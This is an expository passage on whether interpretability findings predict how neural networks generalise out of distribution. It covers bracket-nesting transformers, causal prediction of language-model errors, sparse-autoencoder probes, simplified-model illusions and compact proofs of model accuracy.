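- The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. For example, `(())` satisfies both and `()))` satisfies neither. A string like `())(()` satisfies only one.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
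|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Opening minus closing so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The string has three brackets of each kind, so the counting rule accepts it. The nesting rule rejects it because the total falls below zero at position 3, which the researchers call a violation.

The networks differed in the number of layers (one, two or three), the number of heads, the strength of the penalty on large weights, and the random seed. All reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings from the training source. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings like the one in the table and counted a rejection as correct. Sixty-six networks accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, and 61 of those had one layer. Twenty-eight rejected at least 90% of the strings, but only three rejected all of them.

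Eighteen networks followed an unexpected rule, accepting a string if its first bracket was an opening one. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because they would have accepted about half of those they should have rejected. A held-out test therefore could not have revealed the rule. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from early in training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

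### Signs of nesting on familiar strings

To predict which rule a network would apply, the researchers recorded how its attention heads behaved on familiar strings. They measured how much weight each head gave to every bracket when the network reached the end of the string, where it makes its decision. In `()))`, positions 3 and 4 are violations. A head that gave the four brackets weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 would separate the violations from the other positions, and so would a head with the opposite preference. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it separated the two kinds of position in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both.

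No one-layer network had such a head. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the new strings. But 32% of those that rejected more than half of the new strings had no hierarchical head, so checking for one would not have identified them.

Li and colleagues also made predictions about networks they had set aside. They compared three predictors: whether a network had hierarchical heads, 15 numbers summarising its attention, and its training settings alone (the number of layers and heads, and the weight penalty). The table gives each predictor's AUC for identifying the nesting networks, where guessing gives 0.5.

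| Information used | New networks, settings seen before | New networks, settings not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If someone has already seen how other networks with the same settings turned out, the settings predict a network's behaviour better than its internals do. For an unfamiliar combination of layers and weight penalty, the settings are little better than guessing, while the internals still help. These predictions are also inductions from some networks to others, and they too become less accurate after a shift.

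The second row of the table shows the result for a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. Its inputs were 15 attention statistics, none of which referred to nesting, and it did slightly better than the sign that a person can understand. Information from inside a network can therefore be evidence about how the network generalises, even if nobody interprets that information. A tester could treat the forest as another opaque model, with inputs that describe networks instead of patients.

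### Networks that form questions

The second experiment used 79 larger transformers that turned English statements into questions. In the training sentences, the first auxiliary verb was always the main clause's, so the networks could learn to move either "the first auxiliary" or "the main auxiliary" to the front. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move," the first rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the second produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

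This time the researchers looked for a head in the first three layers that gave more than a fifth of its weight to the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 networks, 59 had such a head, and 76% of those mostly applied the main-auxiliary rule to new sentences. Of all the networks that mostly applied this rule, 85% had such a head.

Checking for the head improves prediction only modestly. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 networks (67%) mostly applied the main-auxiliary rule, so predicting that rule for every network would have been right about 67% of the time. Predicting it only for networks with the head would have been right about 72% of the time. However, the networks' settings could not have helped at all, because the networks had the same design and differed essentially only in their random seeds. In a separate test on networks set aside, the head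 gave an AUC of 0.76.

### Predicting a rule without causing it

A part of a network can indicate that the network follows a rule without helping to apply it. To check whether the attention heads helped, Li and colleagues made every head in the bracket networks spread its weight evenly over all the earlier tokens, which removes any preference for violations. They then measured how many of the new strings the networks still rejected.

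The effect of flattening the attention depended on the kind of hierarchical head. Some heads always favour violations. Others, called sign-matching heads, favour violations only if the last bracket is itself a violation, and otherwise favour the remaining positions. The new strings all have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so the last bracket is never a violation. In `())(()`, a head of the first kind would put most weight on position 3, and a sign-matching head would favour the other five. With the attention flattened, networks with heads of the first kind rejected fewer of the new strings, as one would expect if the nesting rule depended on those heads. Networks with sign-matching heads rejected more, so these heads had interfered with the nesting rule, even though they were about as strongly associated with it as the other kind.

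The appendix qualifies this result, for which the researchers had classified the heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they instead classified them by their behaviour on familiar strings, which is all that a forecaster could observe, flattening the attention tended to reduce nesting for both kinds of head. This is probably partly because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on the new ones. The experiment therefore shows that a sign of nesting can work against it, but a forecaster could not have told from familiar strings alone which heads did so.

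Ablation on familiar strings was also a poor guide to what each part did on new ones. Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and the correlation between its effects on familiar and new strings was 0.24. Testing only familiar strings would therefore have suggested that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suggest that networks contain backup mechanisms that can compensate for a missing part on familiar inputs but become unreliable on others.

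They conclude that an interpretation can be useful for prediction even if it doesn't identify a cause. They compare this with genetics, where researchers can link red hair to a person's response to painkillers without supposing that the hair causes it. The comparison is fair, but it also implies that such an indicator is no guide to fixing a network. A developer who strengthened the sign-matching heads to make a network nest more reliably might make it less reliable. Researchers also have to check the indicator on many networks whose out-of-distribution behaviour they already know, and it may not carry over to networks trained in another way.

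Li and colleagues acknowledge that they knew the competing rules in advance and could train hundreds of models, which is rarely possible in practice. In larger networks, a single head matters less, and it is harder to know what pattern to look for. They also claim only that prediction and cause can conflict, not that they generally do. In the question-forming networks, ablating the predictive heads changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point in either direction.

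### Checking whether a language model still uses its method

Causal evidence does better in a study that tried to predict something different, whether each of a language model's answers would be correct. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. For each task, they chose two ways of changing the prompts that should not affect the correct answer but made the model less accurate, such as adding typing errors or translating the names.

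In one of the tasks, the model must complete a sentence such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to". The answer is Anna, because her name is not repeated. Earlier researchers had found that models solve this task by computing whether the answer is the first or the second name. Huang and colleagues began by finding the part of the model's internal state that carries this information. They copied candidate parts from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another and checked whether the answer changed as expected.

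Their best method, counterfactual simulation, uses the same kind of copying. Suppose a new prompt reads "Carla and David went to the shop, and Carla gave a drink to", and the model answers "David", the second name. The researchers copy the relevant part of the model's internal state on this prompt into its state on the prompt about Anna and Ben. If that part encodes "second name", the model should now answer "Ben". They repeat this with several prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. The more often the answer changes as expected, the more likely the model used its usual method on the new prompt and "David" is correct. Counterfactual simulation needs no examples of wrong answers.

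They compared it with two common alternatives. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it gave to its own answer. The other is a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell correct answers from wrong ones using the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, whether or not that state affects the answer. Half of the test answers were correct. The table gives the AUC for one change in each task, and for the confidence method it uses the best of the scores they tried.

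| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a price is within a range, new currency | 96% to 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Completing the sentence about two people, names in another language | 98% to 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, different worked examples in the prompt | 90% to 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
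| Multiple-choice exam questions, distracting text | 65% to 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, rephrased prompt | 97% to 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten changes, and Huang and colleagues report that it improved the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its advantage was much less consistent in-distribution. On prices in the usual currency, the probe reached 0.955 and counterfactual simulation 0.907. Many internal features correlated with correct answers on familiar prompts, but few still did after a change, and those few tended to be the ones the model used to produce its answers.

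The advantage was also smaller where researchers knew less about the model's method. On the exam questions, which cover 57 subjects that share little except their format, the model's confidence was almost as good a guide. Some parts in early layers had strong effects on the answer but were poor predictors of whether it would be correct, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers must propose the model's method before they can look for it, and that the technique for finding the relevant part assumes the model stores the information in a linear form.

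These results don't contradict those on brackets. Li and colleagues predicted which rule a whole network would follow, while Huang and his co-authors predicted single answers from one model. The interventions also differed. Flattening a head's attention tests whether the network needs a pattern, but a network with backups may still work without a pattern it normally uses. Copying a state from one prompt to another tests whether that state carries particular information. Together, the two studies suggest that an internal feature can predict behaviour without causing it, but that causal features are usually safer predictors after the inputs shift.

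### A harder test in mathematics

Both studies dealt mostly with tasks whose solutions are easy to state. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets up a competition on problems from mathematical olympiads. Entrants receive a problem that a strong model has solved, such as finding a length in a triangle, and must predict whether the model will still solve it after a specified kind of change, such as different side lengths. They may use anything they can measure inside the model.

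The organisers tried two simple methods on a model with about eight billion parameters, where guessing would be right half of the time. A probe of the model's internal state was right in up to 58.4% of cases (±7.5 points), a lead over guessing only slightly larger than its uncertainty. A method based on signs of the model's confidence while it wrote out its reasoning reached 69.2% (±10.1 points). Both are starting points for entrants to improve on. Neither uses a known account of how the model solves olympiad problems, as counterfactual simulation would, and nobody has a simple one comparable to "first or second name".

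### Interpretation held to the standards of a test

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretation should count as a way of evaluating models, alongside test scores. They set three requirements for a claim about a model's workings. It must be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could show it to be wrong. It must be reproducible, meaning that repeating the analysis gives the same result. And it must predict what the model will do in new conditions.

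Their main example is a program that translates "the doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, which requires choosing a gender for "doctor". Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, and researchers find a unit in the network that makes the translation masculine. "This unit responds to doctors" and "this unit responds to men" fit the training data equally well. The model is biased if the first description is correct, but may not be if the second is. Ablating the unit on training sentences would have the same effect in either case. The two descriptions lead to different predictions only for sentences about women who are doctors or men who are not.

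This is Goodman's problem, applied to descriptions of a network instead of emeralds. Familiar inputs alone cannot show which description is right. Li and colleagues could confirm that a hierarchical head was a sign of nesting only by testing networks on strings where the rules gave different answers. An interpretation therefore doesn't replace tests on new inputs, but it can show which tests are worth running. For example, someone who has the two descriptions of the unit needs only a few well-chosen sentences to decide between them, such as sentences about female doctors, which a test score alone would give no particular reason to try.

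Lee and colleagues rate four common families of methods against their conditions and find that none clearly meets all three. They rate attention patterns lowest, as failing every condition. That is too harsh as a general judgement of whether attention patterns can predict behaviour, since patterns on familiar strings did predict how Li and colleagues' networks would treat new ones. But the effects of ablation on familiar strings correlated only weakly with its effects on new ones, which supports Lee and colleagues' demand that researchers check claims about how a network works out of distribution.

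### Changing which rule a network learns

Researchers might be able to change how a network generalises if they know what inside the network determines it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a review, suggests rewarding a network during training for relying on the internal parts that support generalisation, but lists this as an open challenge. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) instead changed the training data, and tested this approach on Li and colleagues' bracket task.

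They start from a theory about which of two solutions training will favour when both fit the data perfectly. Each solution has a local learning coefficient, λ, which is a measure of how precisely the weights have to be set to keep the error low. If many small changes to the weights make no difference, λ is low. For n training cases, and leaving out smaller terms, the theory gives the odds of solution A over solution B as

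odds = n^(λ_B − λ_A)

With 10,000 cases and a coefficient 0.5 lower for A, the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of A. The theory thus describes an inductive bias towards solutions that are simple in one particular sense, but it does not imply that the simpler solution is the one people want.

Wang and Murfet estimated how each training string affected the coefficients of the counting and nesting solutions. Giving more weight to strings that raise the coefficient of the unwanted solution should make training less likely to produce it. The strings whose effects on the two coefficients differed most were almost nested or had almost equal numbers of brackets. When Wang and Murfet retrained networks on the reweighted data, the share that learned each rule shifted as intended. They also sped up or delayed the formation of a known mechanism in a language model with three million parameters.

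The theory concerns an idealised form of learning, and Wang and Murfet say it is still a hypothesis that ordinary training favours the same solutions. Their success supports that hypothesis for small networks. A simpler remedy for brackets is to add some strings like `())(()` to the training data, marked as invalid. Their method would be more valuable where nobody can supply such cases, as with asthma patients who never received intensive care. But it needs estimates for both solutions, so someone must already have identified them and know which one is wanted.

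The experiment is evidence that a network's internal workings are relevant to how it generalises, because the researchers used measurements of those workings to choose which data to change. It doesn't show that networks generalise better when people can understand them. A network retrained to apply the nesting rule is no easier to understand than one that applies the counting rule, and the researchers calculated the adjustment before they found a readable description of the important strings.

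## When an interpretation itself fails to generalise

Researchers usually interpret a network by studying it on a sample of inputs, and then apply the interpretation to inputs outside the sample. This is also an induction, and it can fail even if nothing in the world has changed. For example, Li and colleagues' ablation results on familiar strings correlated only weakly with their results on new strings.

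### Induction about a model and about the world

Suppose a tester adds asthma to the records of 500 pneumonia patients, finds that a network's predicted risk falls every time, and concludes that asthma lowers this network's predictions. The network may still respond differently to the next record. For example, asthma might raise the predicted risk for patients with kidney disease, which none of the 500 had. Or the network may respond as expected but underestimate the patient's risk, because the hospital has stopped sending asthma patients to intensive care.

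We make an induction about the model when we expect the network to treat the next record like the last 500, and one about the world when we expect asthma patients to go on surviving. Hume's worry that nature may change its course applies only to the induction about the world. A network with fixed weights is a mathematical function, so unless someone has built in randomness, the same record will produce the same prediction next year. Anyone with the record can run the network and see the prediction, but they have to wait to find out what happens to the patient.

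Goodman's puzzle applies to the model, as it did to the unit in the translation program that might respond either to doctors or to men. A readable model such as CRB-65 avoids this difficulty. Its four lines are the model itself, so a reader knows how it scores every possible patient and needs induction only to draw conclusions about the world.

### Simplified copies that stop matching

To understand a network, researchers often replace part of it with something simpler and study the simplified copy. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether such copies still behave like the original on new kinds of input. They trained small transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and scored them on choosing the right closing bracket. The original networks were always right on familiar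 structures, almost always right on unseen structures, and right about 75% of the time on more deeply nested strings.

Inside such a network, a list of numbers represents each bracket. The researchers recorded the lists that determine one layer's attention on 1,000 training strings, found the directions along which these lists varied most, and discarded the other directions. With only four directions left, the copy made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar structures. On unfamiliar structures, the copy's predictions often differed from those of the original, which was still almost always right.

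As a simplified example, suppose a network represents each bracket by two numbers. The first is 10 at odd depths and −10 at even depths, and the second is the depth itself. If the familiar strings are only two levels deep, the first number varies far more, so a researcher might simplify the network by keeping only that number. This loses nothing on those strings, because odd always means depth one and even always means depth two. In strings three levels deep, odd could mean depth one or three, and the simplified version can no longer tell them apart as the original network does. Friedman and colleagues similarly found that simplified representations kept coarse features, such as whether a depth was odd or even, but lost finer ones that the network needed on new strings.

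Another simplification, which didn't depend on any data, made the attention head put all of its weight on the bracket it already favoured most. The simplified network matched the original on unfamiliar structures but was slightly more accurate on deeper strings, so anyone who relied on it would have expected the original to generalise better than it does.

The researchers found similar gaps in larger networks that predicted the next character of computer code. These networks were trained on Java, and their simplified versions matched them less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but not on more deeply nested Java. One attention head seemed to copy words from earlier in the code. Among the characters in repeated words that the original predicted correctly, the version with this head simplified agreed with it on 75% in Java and on as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language.

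Friedman and colleagues point to a similar problem in neuroscience. Early studies of the retina used simple bars and grids as stimuli. But some retinal cells respond only to an object that moves differently from its background, so those studies could not have revealed what these cells do. The network experiments were also limited, because the networks were small and the researchers simplified only one part at a time. They suspect that simplifying several parts together would produce larger differences.

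### Readable features on new inputs

In a language model, the internal state at each position is a list of thousands of numbers, few of which have a meaning that people can name. A linear probe classifies inputs by a weighted sum of all these numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite each state as a sum:

state ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₖdₖ

After training, b and the directions d₁ to dₖ stay fixed, while the strengths z₁ to zₖ depend on the input. There may be more than a hundred thousand directions, but for any one input nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers call the directions "features" and label each one by reading texts in which its strength is high. A probe that uses only a few labelled features is much easier to understand than a linear probe.

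Some researchers expected it to generalise better too, because it would have less room for misleading associations. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with Gemma 2 9B, a chat model with about nine billion parameters. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to detect harmful intent and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. The test prompts included unfamiliar jailbreaks, wordings designed to make a model comply with a harmful request.

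The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 in-distribution and about 0.999 on the new prompts. Probes with a moderate number of features, around 20, did almost as well in-distribution but clearly worse on the new prompts. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Probes with a single feature could not fit the training prompts well.

This is partly because an autoencoder's sum only approximates the original state. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the approximation instead, its score was 0.0018 lower on held-out prompts from the training source and 0.048 lower on the new, out-of-distribution prompts. The second drop is about 27 times as large, so a test on familiar prompts alone would have suggested that the autoencoder left out almost nothing important.

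*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes built from sparse autoencoder features with probes trained on the model's whole state, using 113 yes-or-no tasks. Eight of the tasks also had test data that differed from the training data, such as sentences in another language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. On this data, feature probes often did worse than logistic regression on the whole state. For test data that resembled the training data, the researchers added feature probes to five standard methods and used validation data to choose the best method for each task. They chose a feature probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding feature probes lowered average performance slightly.

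Reading the features still had some value. On three of the shifted tasks, the researchers told a language model how the test data would differ, then had it rank the eight features in a probe by how relevant their descriptions were. For the task of detecting the phrase "living room", the top-ranked feature responded to mentions of living rooms and the lowest-ranked to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for this task and by 0.052 for another. For the third task, the researchers concluded that the probe needed all eight features.

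Smith and colleagues also learned from one feature that, among their training prompts, only the harmless ones contained questions. They removed this pattern and others like it before training the final probes, which probably helped the linear probe as well. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could reveal similar faults in data.

The less readable probe generalised and the features did not, but these results don't show exactly why. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model may have no simple concept of harmful intent for an autoencoder to find, that the autoencoder may have missed it, or that the autoencoder may have features for misleading clues as well as relevant ones. The results do count against the interpretation that the few features which identify harmful requests in the training data also identify them in general.

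### Adjusting an explainer after a shift

A network's states usually vary mainly along a limited number of directions, and a distribution shift can change which ones. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, argue that this is why autoencoders become less faithful to a network on new inputs. Suppose that a state consists of only two numbers, that all familiar states lie along a horizontal line, and that the autoencoder has one horizontal feature. If the states for new inputs lie along a line at an angle θ to it, the feature misses a share of their squared length equal to

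sin²θ

This is 0 at 0°, 25% at 30° and 75% at 60°.

Lim and colleagues shifted the inputs to a small artificial network step by step. As the shift grew, the autoencoder's directions matched the network's less closely, and the error in reconstructing the states increased. They then tested two language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, on web text from after the models' training, financial filings, and prompts designed to provoke false answers. For these models, they mainly compared methods on shifted inputs, and those comparisons do not show how much more faithful the same explanations were on familiar inputs.

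The proposed remedy adjusts the directions without changing which features respond to an input or how strongly. It first rotates the directions towards those along which the states vary on the new inputs, then refits them to reconstruct those states better. This takes about 2,000 unlabelled recorded states and a few seconds of computing. To measure faithfulness, the researchers removed the 32 features that the explanation ranked as most important to a prediction and recorded how far the model's score for that prediction fell. A larger drop means the explanation identified features that mattered more. The table gives results for GPT-2 Small on the prompts that provoke false answers, using a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input.

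| Adjustment | Mismatch in directions | Drop after removing the top features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refitting only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Rotation, then refitting | 1.59 | 0.96 |

Rotation alone removed the mismatch completely but made the explanation less faithful, so the mismatch can't be the only problem. Combining the two steps gave the best result here and in most of the other comparisons, though on the larger Llama-3.1-8B the drop increased only from 0.789 to 0.794.

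The method needs states from the new inputs, so it can repair an interpretation after a shift but cannot show in advance whether the interpretation will hold. Lim and colleagues also note that a feature's meaning and its effect on the output depend on its direction. Anyone who adjusts the directions therefore has to recheck the old labels.

### Many interpretations of one network

Even without a shift, the same evidence can support several interpretations, much as the same records can support several models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same states of the same model and changed only the random seed. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared across seeds. They recommend treating the features as a useful way to break up the states, not as a complete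 list of what the model uses.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single feature can often be broken down further. A feature for "Einstein", for example, splits into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of four leading designs found only 7–9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. So an autoencoder can reconstruct states fairly well from mostly wrong features.

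Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for them to list the possible interpretations. One network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be broken into steps in several ways.

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A but not B | B but not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
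| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network could compute "A or B" and "A and B", and output 1 when only "A or B" is true. Or it could compute "A but not B" and "B but not A", and output 1 when either is true. The two methods always give the same output, so only the intermediate steps can show which one a network uses.

The network had two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues found 85 different parts of it that could compute XOR on their own. They could interpret the units in each part as logical steps in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. They also started from two candidate methods and looked for units that responded to interventions exactly as each method required. They found another 159 matches, with some for each method.

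For networks trained on one logical function, the median number of interpretations of the first kind rose from 38 with two units per layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on up to four functions at once reduced this number. Preferring the smallest working part of the network didn't single out one interpretation either.

Someone who opened the two gearboxes could see whether there were three gears or five. Méloux and colleagues could already see every weight and unit in their networks, yet thousands of interpretations still met the usual criteria for a good one. Their networks were tiny, and they accept that language models may be different, but they argue that someone needs to show why the problem would disappear in a larger network.

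### Good enough for a stated range

Perhaps an interpretation doesn't have to be the only correct one. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different quantities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that people who only want to predict or control a network could accept several interpretations in the same way.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend a method for locating variables inside networks against critics who claimed it can produce illusions. They show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by the critics' definition. Smith and colleagues likewise think a decent approximation may be enough for debugging a model or detecting deception, even if nobody ever finds the model's "true" features.

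This reply works for the XOR network if the user only wants to predict its output, since all the interpretations agree on the four combinations of 0 and 1. It works less well for the simplified bracket networks, which stopped matching the originals when the inputs changed. There, "good enough" must mean good enough for a particular range of inputs, and users must be able to tell whether an input falls within it. They can do this for "strings nested up to ten deep" by counting the brackets, but "inputs like those in the sample" is too vague to check. An interpretation limited to such inputs gives little more assurance than a held-out test.

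One successful test outside the sample does not justify trusting an interpretation across a much wider range. The copy that put all its attention on one bracket matched the original on unfamiliar structures, but not on deeper strings. A researcher who had tested only unfamiliar structures might have concluded that the copy was safe to use on out-of-distribution inputs in general.

### Proofs that cover every input

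If the range is finite, researchers can sometimes avoid sampling. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The most direct way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. This took about 140 trillion arithmetic operations per network and showed that the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

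Checking every input requires no interpretation, but it soon becomes impossible as inputs get longer. Each additional number in the input multiplies the cases by 64. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts.

Gross and colleagues found shorter proofs by first working out how the networks operate. The single attention head gives larger numbers more weight, multiplying the weight by about 3.4 for each increase of 1. The network then copies the number with the most weight to the output. For the input 20, 50, 52, 5, the head gives about 92% of the weight to 52 and almost all the rest to 50, so the network outputs 52.

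One of their proofs uses the fact that the head takes a weighted average. If the network correctly outputs 52 for (20, 20, 52, 5), (50, 50, 52, 5) and a few similar inputs, it must also output 52 for the mixture (20, 50, 52, 5). So the proof only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. The researchers also saved computation by assuming the worst possible order for the numbers. The proof takes about 34 million operations but guarantees an accuracy of only 95.31% on average.

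Even shorter proofs bound different parts of the calculation separately, which can greatly lower the guarantee. Suppose a network's margin, the right answer's score minus that of the highest-scoring wrong answer, is the sum of two parts. The answer is correct if the margin is above zero.

| Last number in the input | Part 1 | Part 2 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Large | −1 | 4 | 3 |

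The margin is always 3, so this network is always right. But a proof that uses the lowest value of each part separately allows for a combination that never occurs, so it can guarantee only a margin of −2, which doesn't establish that any answer is correct. Someone who understands that Part 2 depends on the last number can add the two parts together before looking for the lowest value, and this recovers the true margin of 3. Gross and colleagues used a correction of this kind, which doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

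| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average of 151 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Limit parts separately, with the correction | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Limit parts separately, without it | 2 million | 34.9% |

All four rows describe the same networks. The guarantees differ because a short proof has to assume the worst case for whatever its interpretation leaves out. The guarantee can therefore also measure how good an interpretation is. Among proofs that relied on the same simplified account of the attention head, the guarantee was higher for networks that fitted the account more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess any account of a network's mechanism, however researchers found it, and cites further work on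 such proofs from 2024 and 2025.

The method faces a serious obstacle in larger networks. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of the attention calculation separately, each error was small. But the proof had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way, so its bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee was useless. They suggest that researchers might settle for guarantees about typical cases. Such a guarantee would assume that the unexplained errors do not reinforce one another, so it would again rely partly on induction about the model.

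### What a proof leaves open

Checking every input removes the need for induction about the network's answers. No untried inputs remain, so there is nothing left to fit a rival description of the kind Goodman might propose, in which the network outputs the smallest number on untried inputs. The shorter proof guarantees correct answers on at least 95.31% of inputs, so the network could still output the smallest number on up to 4.69% of them.

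These percentages count every input equally. In a typical network, the copying step is unreliable for numbers below about seven. Only around 0.01% of inputs consist entirely of such numbers, so this weakness hardly affects the average, but a person who entered only small numbers would encounter it constantly. Gross and colleagues explain that their method also works when some inputs are more common than others, but someone still has to predict how common each input will be, which requires induction about the world.

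The task was also unusually well suited to proof because arithmetic determines which of four numbers is the largest, whereas no definition determines which patients will die. The hospital that recorded three findings could distinguish only eight kinds of patient, so checking a network on all eight could prove that it predicts death exactly when a patient is confused. That proof would be no evidence about whether the three unseen kinds of patient survive. Similarly, a proof covering every possible record could establish that a network lowers the predicted risk for patients with asthma, but not that it is safe to send them home.
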